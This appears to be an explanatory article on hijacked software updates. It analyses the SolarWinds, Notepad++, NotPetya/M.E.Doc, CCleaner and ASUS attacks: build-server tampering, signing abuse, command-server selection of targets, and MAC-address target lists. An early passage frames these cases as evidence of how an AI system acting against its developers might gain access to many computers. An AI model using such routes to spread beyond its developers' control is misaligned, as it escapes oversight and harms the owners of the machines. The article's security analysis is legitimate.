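# Hijacked software updates as a way to spread malware to many computers

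## What is an update channel, and where can it be taken over?

Software makers send out new code to fix bugs and security holes in programs that people have already installed. A program on the user's machine, called the updater, downloads and installs this code, often automatically. The update channel is everything that builds and delivers an update: the computers that build it, the key that signs it, the servers and networks that carry it, and the updater. Anyone who controls enough of this channel can run code on every machine that accepts the update.

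*Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gives two reasons why update channels attract attackers. Many products, especially antivirus and network-management tools, run with high privileges on nearly every machine in an organisation, and customers tend to accept whatever privileges the installer requests. These products also contact their vendors often, so malicious code that arrives as an update passes firewalls that would block traffic from an unknown source. The guide describes these attacks as technically difficult and slow, and so more typical of state-backed groups than of ordinary criminals.

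People who study AI risk discuss hijacked updates because an AI system acting against its developers' wishes could seek access to many computers that those developers don't control. Update channels already install new code on large numbers of machines, so past hijackings by human attackers give some evidence of what such a system might gain.

### One update, from source code to running program

An update begins as source code, the text that programmers write and keep in a shared repository. An attacker who can alter the repository can put anything into the product, and the main remaining obstacle is another person reading the change. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software against tampering, cites an attack on the web programming language PHP, in which someone broke into the project's own code server and inserted two malicious changes.

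The build system then turns the source code into the program that customers run. An attacker who controls it can add malicious code to the program without changing the source code in the repository. This happened at SolarWinds, whose Orion software monitors corporate and government networks. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that worked on the investigation, describes a tool on the build server that monitored running processes to detect when Orion was being compiled, swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* confirms that the intruders never modified the repository, so reviewing the code there would not have revealed the backdoor. The intruders made a test run in October 2019, and SolarWinds released versions containing the backdoor between March and June 2020.

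A second, independent build would still stop an attacker at this point. SolarWinds has since begun building its software in three separate environments and comparing the results. SLSA relies on provenance, a signed record of which build platform produced a file and from which source. An intruder on the build platform may be able to forge that record, so the higher SLSA levels demand more of the platform.

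Next, the vendor signs the finished program with a secret key. An attacker who obtains the key can make any file look like the vendor's work, but still needs a server or a position on the network to get the file to users.

The vendor uploads the program and a manifest to a server, which often belongs to someone else, such as a volunteer or a content-delivery company. The manifest is a small file that the updater reads to find out which version is current and where to download it. An example published by Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, contains a version number, a download address, a file name, the file's size and hash (a short fingerprint of its contents), and the command that starts the installation. An attacker on the server can replace the program, the manifest or both. The substitutes fail if the updater checks signatures and the vendor keeps the signing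 key elsewhere, but many products have lacked such a check.

The updater contacts the server at a set interval. Chrome's does so every five hours, according to Omaha Consulting's *Chromium Updater ("Omaha 4") Tutorial* (2025). Even so, a vendor may offer a new version to a small share of machines first. An attacker on the network between the updater and the server can answer in the server's place. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) lists several ways to get into that position, including diverting internet routes and placing false records in the name servers that translate site names into addresses.

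The usual defence is HTTPS, an encrypted connection that lets the updater confirm it has reached the right server. HTTPS gives no protection once an intruder is on that server, because the server holds the connection's key and the updater will receive the intruder's files over a connection it trusts. Google also protects the server's replies cryptographically, separately from HTTPS, and Chromium states that interception is impossible even on a network where the HTTPS encryption has failed.

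The last steps are verification and installation. The updater checks the file against its signature or hash and, if they match, runs it, often with rights to change any part of the system. Once installed, malicious code usually still has to contact its operator. SolarWinds counts customers as unharmed if they installed the compromised version of Orion on a server without internet access.

### What a valid signature proves

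Code signing uses a pair of keys. The vendor keeps the private key secret and either builds the public key into the updater or gets a certificate from a certificate authority, which checks identities and ties the key to the vendor's name. To sign a program, the vendor computes its hash, a value that changes if any byte of the file changes, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The updater computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it.

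Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues (2018), in *Security Considerations for Code Signing*, a white paper from the US standards institute NIST and the National Security Agency, word the result with care. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the code since signing, and it identifies who controlled the code at that moment. Whether the code is harmless is a separate matter. As Krebs on Security (2021) reported, SolarWinds itself signed the backdoored Orion and sent it out through its own update process. The check worked exactly as designed, on every machine. (The malicious ASUS updates of 2018 likewise carried genuine company certificates.)

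An attacker can get malicious files signed without stealing the key. In August 2008, intruders gained access to a system that Red Hat, a Linux distributor, used for signing. Special hardware guarded the key, and Red Hat believes it never leaked, but the intruders had the system sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for remote login. Samuel and colleagues therefore treat the power to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to holding the key. That is right for the user, but the difference may matter to the vendor, because evicting the intruder ends the signing, while a stolen key keeps working until every updater rejects it.

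Getting updaters to reject a key can be hard. Fedora, another Linux distribution, had a similar break-in that month and sent its users a replacement key in a package signed with the old, possibly stolen one. Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework, a set of rules for updaters, to keep updates secure when keys are stolen. It requires signatures from several keys, stored separately, and makes trust expire unless the vendor renews it. But in their threat model, the vendor's internal processes are secure. Requiring several signatures would not have stopped the backdoored Orion update if the keyholders signed whatever the build system produced.

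There is also the question of what the signature covers. Debian, a Linux distribution, signs an index that lists the hash of every package, while the RPM system signs packages one by one, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains. An updater that verifies the program but not the manifest knows that the file is genuine. It does not know that the file is the right one. The Update Framework's *Security* describes how an attacker can exploit this:

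- In a rollback attack, the updater receives an older, properly signed version with a known hole, which the attacker uses later.
- In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps replaying an old manifest, so that the machine never learns of a fix.
- In a wrong-software attack, the file is authentic but belongs to a different product.

None of these immediately runs the attacker's own code, so they matter less for mass infection than a swapped program does. But they can keep a machine open to a second method of entry.

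In 2025, attackers redirected some of the update traffic for Notepad++, a free Windows text editor whose updater verified neither the installer's signature nor the manifest. The Hacker News' *Notepad Hacked* (2026) reports that the maintainer, Don Ho, said the break-in happened at the hosting provider and not through flaws in the editor's code. The attackers did get in through the host, but the missing checks in the updater let them put malware on users' machines. According to Help Net Security's *Notepad++ secures update channel in wake of supply chain compromise* (2026), version 8.8.9 made the updater verify the installer's signature in December 2025, and version 8.9.2 made it verify the manifest as well in February 2026. Between those releases, someone who altered the manifest could no longer deliver a foreign program but could still influence which genuine file the updater fetched.

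Ho's description of the repaired process as "effectively unexploitable" seems too strong, because verifiers can also have bugs. *Security and Reliability*, the security log for the Mac application updater Sparkle, records a flaw that let an attacker replace a signed update despite the signature check, until version 2.6.4 fixed it. Signed manifests are also far from standard. Sparkle has offered the option to require them only since version 2.9, and leaves it off by default.

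### Takeover without a break-in at the vendor

Attackers have entered update channels at six points: the developer's account or ownership of the product, the build system, the signing key, the vendor's server (or the company that hosts it), the network path, and an updater that was untrustworthy when it left the factory.

Cooper and colleagues explain that an app store holds the signing key itself. Developers submit a new version, and the store confirms their identity, vets the program to some degree, signs it and publishes it. Someone who steals a developer's login or buys the product can therefore submit a malicious version by the normal route, and the store will sign and publish it unless the vetting catches it.

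An untrustworthy supplier of a device's software doesn't need to break into the updater, because it already controls it. In a 2016 example from CISA, a US phone manufacturer used software from a foreign company, and the phones recorded their owners' call and text histories and sent them to a foreign server every 72 hours. SLSA states that it has no solution for malicious producers of closed-source software.

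Checking signatures on both the program and the manifest therefore stops an attacker who controls only the server or only the network path, but it does little against attacks at the other four points.

### Updates and installers

Several famous attacks described as hijacked updates spread only partly through automatic updates, or not at all. In an automatic update, an updater already on the machine fetches the malicious file and runs it. A trojanised installer is genuine software with malicious code added, placed on the official download page, and it infects people who download and run it. This difference affects reach, the number of machines on which the attacker's code ran. An updater can reach most existing users within a few update checks, while an installer infects people only as they download it.

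MITRE ATT&CK's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, has examples of each. The group behind NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017, replaced a legitimate update of a Ukrainian accounting program. In the CCleaner case, a signed version of the PC-cleaning tool on its distribution site contained malicious code. The Dragonfly group placed trojanised installers for industrial control software where vendors offered their downloads.

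Whether a case counts as an update hijacking depends on how the file reached the machine. SolarWinds is a mixed case. The poisoned Orion software went out through the company's update process, but some customers downloaded it and never installed it, so installation evidently required a person to act. Notepad++ is the reverse of the CCleaner pattern. The altered manifest pointed chosen users to a trojanised installer, while people who downloaded the editor by hand from the official site were safe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Notepad++ update server hijacked in targeted attacks*.

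### Stages of infection, and what the numbers count

Attackers who reach thousands of machines rarely want all of them. They commonly send every machine a small first stage, malware that reports to a command server, which the attacker uses to give it orders. An automatic test or a person then selects which machines receive the second stage, the malware that carries out the attacker's main goal.

In the SolarWinds attack, according to Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, the Orion server downloaded the update, and the backdoor then sent out requests containing information that identified the organisation. The attackers marked some organisations as interesting and needed an additional payload to go further into their networks. Palo Alto Networks saw the beginning of this on its own Orion server. A short connection on 29 September 2020 brought no malicious content but probably labelled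 the server for later, and a second followed six days later. The Notepad++ attackers selected their victims earlier, before sending anything, so most users never received even a first stage.

Because of this narrowing, one attack can produce very different victim counts. In December 2020, SolarWinds told the US financial regulator that about 33,000 of its more than 300,000 customers used Orion, and that fewer than 18,000 might have installed the malicious version, Krebs on Security (2020) reported. The company later explained that the 18,000 figure came from download records, and included customers who never installed the file and others whose servers had no internet access. It estimated from a sample of network data that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers.

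SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low number, but US agencies had already reported in January 2021 that, of roughly 18,000 affected customers, "a much smaller number" had seen further activity on their systems, in a joint statement published by CISA (2021). By then, they had identified fewer than ten government agencies in the smaller group.

Even these figures count organisations, and none of the published totals is a count of computers. A customer may run one or more Orion servers, and an intruder who starts from one may reach many other machines that never received the update.

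## How did an accounting program's updates spread NotPetya?

Ukrainian businesses use M.E.Doc, an accounting program from the local company Intellect Service, to send reports to the tax authorities. On 27 June 2017, the program's update channel delivered NotPetya, malware that looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid.

Most of what is known about the hijacking comes from two security firms. ESET (2017) analysed the malware and the M.E.Doc updates. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, examined logs and code provided by the software's vendor, Intellect Service.

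According to Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news site, Intellect Service publicly announced a virus attack on its servers, later removed the statement, and denied that its update servers were the source. Talos suspected M.E.Doc within hours, partly because the usual signs of other routes were missing. In the conference talk *Nyetya Malware & MeDoc Connection*, Talos researchers Rascagneres and Maynor recall that their decoy machines had caught no new samples and that neither network scanning nor phishing had risen much. Logs from infected computers pointed to the accounting program.

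### A backdoor in the update check

ESET found a backdoor in three M.E.Doc updates, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June 2017. It was part of a five-megabyte module that also held a lot of legitimate code, and the routine that checks for new versions started it. ESET thought it very unlikely that anyone could have built it without M.E.Doc's source code. US prosecutors later alleged that the attackers did have access to the code, in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), an indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers. (The indictment dates the third update to 21 June.)

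The backdoor contacted only M.E.Doc's own update server, which a firewall or administrator was less likely to notice than contact with an unfamiliar command server. Its requests looked like ordinary update checks and carried stolen data in cookies, small pieces of text that accompany a web request. Talos found that it sent these requests every two minutes, and that the server's reply could contain commands and a new interval between requests. With these commands, the attackers could repeatedly run programs on any computer with the backdoor, copy files from it and install more malware.

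The attackers could also use the backdoor to identify whose machine it was on. Every organisation that does business in Ukraine has a unique number, called an EDRPOU, which accounting software has to store. One installation may keep the books of several organisations, so the backdoor collected every EDRPOU in the program's data. It also collected email and proxy settings, including their passwords. According to the indictment, the officers began studying the EDRPOU system in April 2017. They sometimes looked up numbers on a website hosted on the update server to identify organisations that had downloaded a malicious update.

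It is less clear how much of this information reached the attackers before the attack. ESET suspected they had installed software on the update server to separate the backdoor's requests from genuine ones, but did not examine the server. Talos found that the server had relayed traffic to an outside machine on both 22 and 27 June. The logs for April and May no longer existed, so Talos could only assume the same had happened then.

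### XData and the clean update of 17 May

The attackers had probably used M.E.Doc's updates for a destructive attack once before. On 18 May 2017, ESET noticed ransomware called XData, mostly in Ukraine, which appeared on computers just after M.E.Doc had run. It infected so few machines that ESET assumed the attackers had tricked people through the program's built-in messaging system. After NotPetya, ESET concluded that XData had also come through the updates.

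Its explanation for the low number is that the vendor accidentally disrupted the attack. The 15 May update contained the backdoor, but the 17 May update did not. The attackers may not have expected the second release, and by the time they sent out XData on 18 May, most users had probably installed the clean version and lost the backdoor.

The dates fit well, but this is still a hypothesis. ESET had earlier suggested that XData might have been a test, and the May backdoor had fewer features than the June one. If ESET is right about the clean update, the attackers could insert code into some releases but did not control the schedule, and the vendor's routine updates kept removing that code without anyone noticing. Seven clean updates came out between 17 May and 21 June, about one every five or six days. The attackers waited five days between the backdoored update of 22 June and the attack,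 so they again risked a clean update removing the backdoor, but ESET lists none in that period.

### Three hours on 27 June

The server logs, with a few outside records, allow a fairly exact reconstruction of the day. Times are in UTC, three hours behind Kyiv.

- **08:57:** Someone logged in to the update server with an administrator's stolen credentials, and gained full control of it about a minute and a half later.
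- **09:11:59:** The first error messages from the relay appeared. The intruder had changed the configuration of the web server so that it passed update requests to a rented machine, which the indictment places in France.
- **About 10:30:** Microsoft (2017) saw M.E.Doc's updater launch the malware on customers' computers.
- **12:31:12:** The relay produced its last error. The intruder restored the original configuration within about two minutes.
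- **19:46:** Someone wiped the rented machine.

Talos saw no newly infected organisation outside the period from 09:11:59 to 12:31:12. It could see only the machines that Cisco's products monitored, but the period matches the server logs, and the prosecutors give almost the same one. Early on, the Talos researchers had run M.E.Doc again and were puzzled when the malware did not appear. The period explains this result, because the relay had closed by the time they ran the program.

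The 22 June update installed the backdoor, not NotPetya itself. On 27 June the backdoor made its usual request, and the rented machine replied with a command to save and run a file. ESET found that one of the backdoor's six commands exactly matched how NotPetya had started on the first infected computers, and Rascagneres and Maynor consider it almost certain that the attackers used these commands.

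The Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a study of the attack on the Danish shipping company Maersk, states that NotPetya arrived with the update on 22 June and lay dormant for five days. That conflicts with the Talos logs and with the indictment, which states that the attackers pushed the malware only on 27 June. The Talos version is better supported because it rests on records from the server itself. It also implies that fewer machines were exposed. A dormant file could have activated on any machine that had installed the update, whereas an order could reach only machines that were running M.E.Doc and made a request during those three hours. Three hours was still plenty of time, because the program checked in every two minutes and it was a Tuesday afternoon in Kyiv.

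### How it crossed borders

The update channel for the accounting program M.E.Doc put NotPetya on computers that ran the program. The malware then spread to other computers by itself, and this spread caused most of the damage abroad.

NotPetya searched each infected computer for passwords and open login sessions, used them to copy itself to other machines on the network, and started the copies with ordinary Windows administration tools. It also carried two exploits, EternalBlue and EternalRomance, for flaws in Windows file sharing. Microsoft had fixed both flaws in March 2017, but NotPetya could still infect a patched computer if it found a working password for that computer on an unpatched neighbour. On some servers it could also obtain a list of the computers in other parts of the company's network. It then restarted each infected machine after ten minutes to an hour.

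Once inside a company, NotPetya spread through the internal network and did not search the open internet for victims. ESET points out that it used EternalBlue only against addresses on the local network, unlike WannaCry, a worm that had used the same exploit shortly before. But a large company's internal network can cover many countries. ESET found that the affected firms outside Ukraine had private network connections to branches or business partners there, and CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-014* (2017), from the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, also noted that many of them had Ukrainian branches.

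The US drug maker Merck had one server in Ukraine that automatically checked for M.E.Doc updates. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a ruling on Merck's insurance claim, the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, reported that NotPetya infected about 10,000 machines across the company's global network within ninety seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes, and more than 40,000 in the end.

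Maersk's Ukrainian office also had M.E.Doc on a server. An administrator had logged in to it the day before the attack, and according to the Idaho National Laboratory, NotPetya stole the administrator's credentials. It spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes and disabled the company's computer systems worldwide in about an hour. Prosecutors traced the first infection at Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, to a connection with another organisation's already infected network rather than to an update.

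Microsoft avoided this by cutting all of Ukraine off from its network. In ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks*, an executive named Arsenault recalls learning that a supplier's device in Ukraine was infected and having seconds to decide what to do. At the speed Merck recorded, a decision that took five minutes would have come too late for many of its machines.

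### Reach and damage

Talos says, without giving a source, that 80% of Ukrainian businesses used M.E.Doc and so could have been reached through its updates. The Ukrainian police confirmed that more than 2,000 companies in the country were affected.

Nobody has published a complete count of infected machines. Microsoft initially reported that more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine had encountered the malware, and that there were infections in 64 other countries. It later put the worldwide total at fewer than 20,000 machines, over 70% of them in Ukraine, according to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*. That total must be too low, since Merck alone had twice as many. Microsoft presumably counted only the machines its own security products monitored, and the Ukrainian share may be just as unreliable.

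*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that Maersk reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. (The Idaho National Laboratory gives 49,000 computers and 3,500 servers, which may count the servers twice.) Together with Merck, that makes roughly 89,000 machines at two companies, though Maersk may have reinstalled some that NotPetya never touched. Very few of these machines can have received anything through the update channel, which shows how far malware can spread from a single infected server on a poorly divided network.

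The most common estimate of the total damage is $10 billion, which the Idaho National Laboratory repeats without a breakdown. For a firmer figure, Crosignani and colleagues added up the costs that eight listed companies had reported. These came to about $1.8 billion, including $670 million at Merck, $400 million at the delivery company FedEx and $300 million at Maersk. They then compared the profits of these companies' customers with those of other firms, and estimated that the customers had lost a further $7.3 billion because their suppliers could not deliver.

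That sample leaves out every company in Ukraine and Russia, as well as hospitals and government agencies. A total of around $10 billion is therefore plausible if it includes customers' losses, but looks high if it covers only the organisations NotPetya infected. The figures for single companies also changed over time. In 2019, Maersk's former technology chief put its loss at $350 million, and Merck later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, according to SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim*.

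### Attribution to Russian military intelligence

The British and American governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018. The UK statement *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* cites a National Cyber Security Centre assessment that the Russian military was "almost certainly responsible". The White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history and described it as part of a Russian effort to destabilise Ukraine. Russia denied involvement.

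The American indictment of October 2020 names six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. It accuses four of them of writing parts of NotPetya and alleges that some of them celebrated afterwards. No trial has tested these accusations, but they agree with separate technical evidence from ESET, which avoids naming governments. In 2018, ESET found strong similarities between a new backdoor from the group behind NotPetya and the malware that had caused a blackout in Ukraine in December 2016.

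### Why the attackers did not pick their victims

The attackers could have used the EDRPOU numbers to choose victims automatically, sending NotPetya to ministries, banks and power companies but not to small businesses. No published account describes such a filter on 27 June, and the rented machine seems to have sent the malware to any backdoored computer that made a request.

The attackers may have been more selective earlier. ESET found that the same group had probably also used M.E.Doc to deliver a separate backdoor for remote access. It speculated that the group had quietly sent such malware to the networks of high-value targets.

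The simplest explanation for the change is that the attackers wanted to do broad damage to Ukraine. They struck on the eve of Constitution Day, a national holiday, and used M.E.Doc, which almost nobody uses without doing business in the country. Talos concluded that the targets were Ukraine and the organisations that had chosen to trade with it. The attackers therefore did not need to sort M.E.Doc's users by EDRPOU number. They may have used the numbers they collected for the earlier spying, or just to see how far their backdoor had spread.

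The victims abroad are harder to explain. ESET believes that the attackers underestimated how far NotPetya would spread, and later described the large companies it hit worldwide as "most probably" unintended collateral damage. Channel Post MEA, a technology news site, reported that the malware's limited reach appeared deliberate to Microsoft, because it limited its own time to spread by restarting the computer.

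These two views are compatible. The attackers may have meant to contain NotPetya by keeping it off the open internet and giving it an hour at most to spread, but neither limit helps much when it can infect 10,000 machines on a company network in ninety seconds. It is hard to believe that Russian officers intended to hit Rosneft, Russia's largest oil producer, which was among the victims. They may have misjudged the risk, or they may not have cared. The prosecutors allege that the unit acted regardless of the consequences for innocent parties.

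Talos was more troubled by the access the attackers had given up. They had been able to run any code they liked at most Ukrainian businesses and many multinationals, and a destructive attack was certain to expose the backdoor and their control of the server. Talos wrote that they had "burned a significant capability" and judged, with moderate confidence, that they were unlikely to have done so unless they already had, or could easily get, similar access to their most important targets.

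ESET's findings offer some support for this. It reports that between January and March 2017 the same attackers broke into another Ukrainian software company and used its private network connections to enter several financial institutions, so M.E.Doc was not their only way in. In April 2018 ESET discovered the group trying to deploy a new backdoor. This shows that the group was still active, but not that it had kept any access from before the attack. Neither firm identified a second update channel that could have replaced M.E.Doc.

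Talos's argument also assumes that the attackers would have kept their access, which is open to doubt. Any clean update could remove the backdoor, as one apparently had in May. XData had already left traces that led to M.E.Doc, although ESET misread them at first. If the attackers expected to lose their access soon, they gave up much less by using it up in one attack. On the day of the attack, someone changed the IP address of a domain from which the group's other backdoor got its commands, so that it no longer led to the attackers' server. This is a small sign that the attackers had planned for exposure.

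## How were a few computers picked out of millions in the CCleaner and ASUS attacks?

Seven weeks after NotPetya, a different group of attackers began spreading malware hidden in CCleaner, a PC-cleaning tool. The malware went out with up to 2.27 million downloads, but the attackers made further use of only 40 computers. Infected machines reported to a command server, which sent a second stage of the malware to the few that the attackers wanted. In 2018, attackers hijacked the update program on ASUS computers. Their malware contained its own list of targets and checked each infected computer against it.

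### Five months inside Piriform

The antivirus firm Avast bought Piriform, the company that made CCleaner, on 18 July 2017. By then the attackers had been in Piriform's network for four months. According to Avast's *Recent findings from CCleaner APT investigation* (2018), they got in at five in the morning on 11 March 2017, through a developer's workstation that was running but unattended. They used TeamViewer, a program for controlling a computer remotely, and logged in at the first attempt, so they must have known the password. Avast guessed that the developer may have used the same password for another service that leaked it.

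The intruders twice failed to install malware because they lacked administrator rights, and succeeded on the third try. They moved to a second unattended computer the next night. Both machines received an early version of the malware later used in the second stage of the CCleaner attack. On 12 April, after several quiet weeks, the intruders installed a spying toolkit called ShadowPad on four computers, including a build server. Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018) reports that ShadowPad recorded keystrokes, including those typed into the programming tool Visual Studio. The attackers had compiled this copy eight days before they installed it, and Avast believes they made it specially for Piriform.

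The attackers had access to the CCleaner build server in April, but the first build with malicious code dates from 2 August. Avast found the long wait interesting but did not explain it. The attackers may have needed the time to prepare their own equipment, since the encryption certificate on their command server dates from 3 July.

### The signed version 5.33

Piriform released the trojanised version, 5.33, on 15 August 2017 and replaced it with 5.34 on 12 September. The program had a valid signature and contained a file path left by the compiler, so Cisco Talos (2017) concluded that someone had probably inserted the malicious code in Piriform's own development or build systems. Talos thought an outside attacker was likely responsible but could not rule out an insider.

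Only the 32-bit Windows version of CCleaner and a related product, CCleaner Cloud, contained the malicious code. The code started when the user opened CCleaner, which then worked as usual.

Version 5.33 of CCleaner probably spread mostly through manually downloaded installers, because the free edition had no automatic updates. This also slowed the repair, because Avast could push a clean build to some customers but had to ask users of the free edition to install one themselves. Avast reported in *Update to the CCleaner 5.33.6162 Security Incident* (2017) that 730,000 people were still using the bad version.

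The first stage waited ten minutes after starting, probably to outlast automated systems that test a program for a fixed time. It stopped if the user was not an administrator. Otherwise it sent the command server a description of the machine, including its name, its network domain (the name under which an organisation groups its computers) and its installed and running programs. Like the M.E.Doc backdoor, it disguised this traffic, here as a request to another Piriform product. It then waited two days before reporting again.

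### The selection rule on the command server

Cisco Talos learned how the targets were selected from an archive of the command server's files that someone gave it. Its follow-up report describes a script that compared each infected computer that contacted the server with three lists: network domains, IP addresses and names of individual computers. A computer that matched could receive the second stage of the malware. A home PC with no company domain would normally match nothing, so the server stored its details and sent nothing back. If a request did not look like it came from the malware, the script redirected the visitor to Piriform's real website.

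The domain list named large technology companies, including Cisco. The attackers could change the list at any time without touching the infected machines, and did so. In *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* (2017), Avast concluded from the logs that the attackers also looked at which organisations were among CCleaner's users and added some that seemed useful. They were interested in internet providers, hosting companies and domain registrars, some of which could have led to further supply chain attacks.

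The attackers also seem to have removed names from their target list. The Taiwanese telecom company Chunghwa Telecom and the Japanese electronics group NEC had the most second-stage machines, but neither was on the list when the server went down. Avast suspects that the attackers removed them once the second stage had arrived.

A domain list is simple to write, but mistakes are easy to make. One entry was a company's name followed by ".sk". Avast, as quoted by ITPro, supposed that the attackers wanted the company's headquarters in South Korea, but ".sk" is Slovakia's domain, so the entry targeted the Slovak branch.

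Talos also found that the database included government machines and machines on domains containing the word "bank". The attackers could have sent any of them the second stage by adding a line to a list. The software inventories would also have let them check in advance whether a later payload would run stably on a particular machine and escape its antivirus program.

### From no known victims to forty

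The reported number of second-stage victims changed three times within weeks. Avast first announced that the second stage had never activated, based on data from the roughly 30% of CCleaner users who also ran Avast's security software. This was a huge sample of ordinary users, but it could easily miss a few machines at large companies, which may well have used other antivirus products.

The server's database soon showed that Avast had been wrong. The surviving tables covered only 12 to 16 September, but in that time more than 700,000 machines had reported to the server and 20 had received the second stage. Avast (2017) corrected itself and placed the 20 machines in eight organisations. It estimated that the full number that received the second stage was "at least in the order of hundreds", because the logs covered little more than three days of a month-long attack.

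This guess turned out to be too high. The logs were short because the server had apparently run out of disk space on 10 September and its database crashed, so the attackers built a new one. But they had first copied the old data to a backup server, which Avast found with help from US law enforcement. The combined record goes back to 18 August and lacks only about 40 hours. It contains 5,686,677 connections from 1,646,536 different PCs, 40 of which received the second stage.

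The attackers reached 20 machines in the attack's last three and a half days, about half of the 40 known deliveries. At that rate, they would have reached about 180 in a month. They may have only just been starting when the server went down on 15 September.

Avast divided the 40 PCs by the 2.27 million downloads of the malicious version and got 0.0018%. Among the PCs that reported to the attackers' server, which were the ones the attackers could have used, the share is about one in 41,000. The gap of some 600,000 machines between the two totals could have several causes: the first stage stopped on accounts without administrator rights, some computers may never have run the program or reached the server, and the record doesn't cover the first three days.

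The second stage reached 40 PCs, but Avast pointed out that its arrival on a PC did not prove that anyone had entered the company's network. This stage was mainly a tool for finding another command server and fetching more code from it. Avast believes ShadowPad was meant to be the third stage, but found no trace of it on customers' machines. Nobody has published what the attackers took from the 40 PCs, if they took anything.

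The uncertainty led to a disagreement over the clean-up. Talos told everyone affected to restore their systems from backups or reinstall them, because other malware might remain. Avast thought this was unnecessary and advised people to update CCleaner. After its correction, Avast kept that advice for home users but told companies to follow their own policies. The full record supports Avast's advice for nearly all home users, though neither firm had that record at the time.

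### A list inside the ASUS updates

ASUS, a Taiwanese computer maker, installs a program called Live Update on most of its computers to fetch new drivers and firmware. Between June and November 2018, attackers used it to send malware from ASUS's official update servers. Most copies of CCleaner 5.33, by contrast, did not arrive through an automatic updater. The security firm Kaspersky found the ASUS attack in January 2019 and named it ShadowHammer.

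Kaspersky (2019) found that the attackers had taken a genuine ASUS program from 2015, overwritten part of it without changing its size, and signed the result with an ASUS certificate. Some users may have noticed something odd. In June 2018, one posted a screenshot to Reddit showing a "critical" ASUS update with no name or version number.

The malware selected targets by MAC address, a normally unique number that identifies a network adapter, such as a laptop's Wi-Fi card. It read the addresses of all the adapters in the computer, turned each into a hash with a standard function called MD5, and looked for the hashes in a table that the attackers had built into the file. If it found a match, it contacted the attackers' server, sent the matching hash to show which target it had reached, and requested the second stage. On every other computer, it wrote a small file containing a date one week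 ahead and sent nothing to the server.

Kaspersky collected 230 different samples of the malware. The samples contained 14 different tables of 8 to 307 entries each, with more than 600 MAC addresses in all. Some entries appeared in every table.

An entry on the list could require two MAC addresses, because some are not unique. Certain versions of VMware, a program that runs a simulated computer inside a real one, create a virtual network adapter with the same address for every user. A Huawei USB modem on the list had the same problem. If the attackers had listed only the VMware address, they would have hit many computers they weren't targeting, so they paired it with the address of a physical adapter in the same machine.

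As a simplified example, suppose that a MAC address is three numbers, and that its hash is found by multiplying them by 3, 5 and 7, adding the results and taking the remainder after dividing by 97. The attackers want one engineer's laptop. Its virtual adapter has the address 50-56-10, which gives 150 + 280 + 70 = 500 and a remainder of 15. Its wired adapter has the address 12-40-75, which gives 36 + 200 + 525 = 761 and a remainder of 82. The attackers put "15 and 82" in the table and send the update to everyone.

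| Laptop | Hash of virtual adapter | Hash of wired adapter | What the malware does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's | 15 | 82 | Both match, so it asks for the second stage |
| A stranger's, with the same virtual adapter | 15 | 34 | Only one matches, so it stays silent |
| A stranger's, without a virtual adapter | none | 71 | Nothing matches, so it stays silent |

Without the second number, the malware would have treated the first stranger's laptop as a target too.

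Pairing also means the usual figure of "600 targets" is probably too high. F-Secure's *A Hammer Lurking In The Shadows* (2019) lists both addresses and devices for twelve samples, and the largest had 433 addresses for 307 devices. If the same ratio holds for the whole collection, 600 addresses would belong to about 425 computers. The true number could still be higher, because Kaspersky may not have found every version of the malware.

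The earliest of F-Secure's samples, from 12 June, had 18 devices on its target list. The attackers only added targets until early September, when the list reached 307, and then began removing them. The list was down to 86 by late September and back to 18 in the last sample, from 19 October, though the attackers had added some new devices in the meantime. F-Secure wondered whether they had worked out a shortlist.

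It is not clear where the addresses came from. A MAC address is not normally sent beyond the local network, so someone must have been near the machine, been inside its network or had records about it. F-Secure noticed that many addresses belonged to wireless adapters and suggested that the attackers had collected them by listening to Wi-Fi networks. Morphisec, a security firm that had helped discover the CCleaner attack, thought the specific combinations of addresses showed considerable earlier reconnaissance. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) raises the possibility that the attackers instead built the list quickly during the operation.

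The growth from 18 to 307 devices fits CERT-EU's suggestion, but the malware on ordinary ASUS victims' computers sent nothing back to the attackers, so they must have got the new addresses from another source. CCleaner's first stage had sent MAC addresses to its command server, and Kaspersky suspects that the same group carried out both attacks, but it doesn't know where the ASUS addresses came from.

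### Two certificates that ASUS could not easily cancel

The attackers signed all the malicious ASUS files with one of two genuine ASUS certificates. They switched to the second apparently because the first expired on 1 August 2018. They left out the signing time that signatures often include, perhaps to make the attack harder to date.

Kaspersky thinks the attackers either copied the certificates or used a computer on ASUS's network that had them installed. ASUS signed its genuine Live Update files with a different, "extended validation" certificate. This type has stricter rules, including special hardware for the key, and Kaspersky believes the attackers could not access the signing device. Live Update would have rejected the malware if it had accepted only files signed with that certificate, but it also accepted files signed with the company's other certificates.

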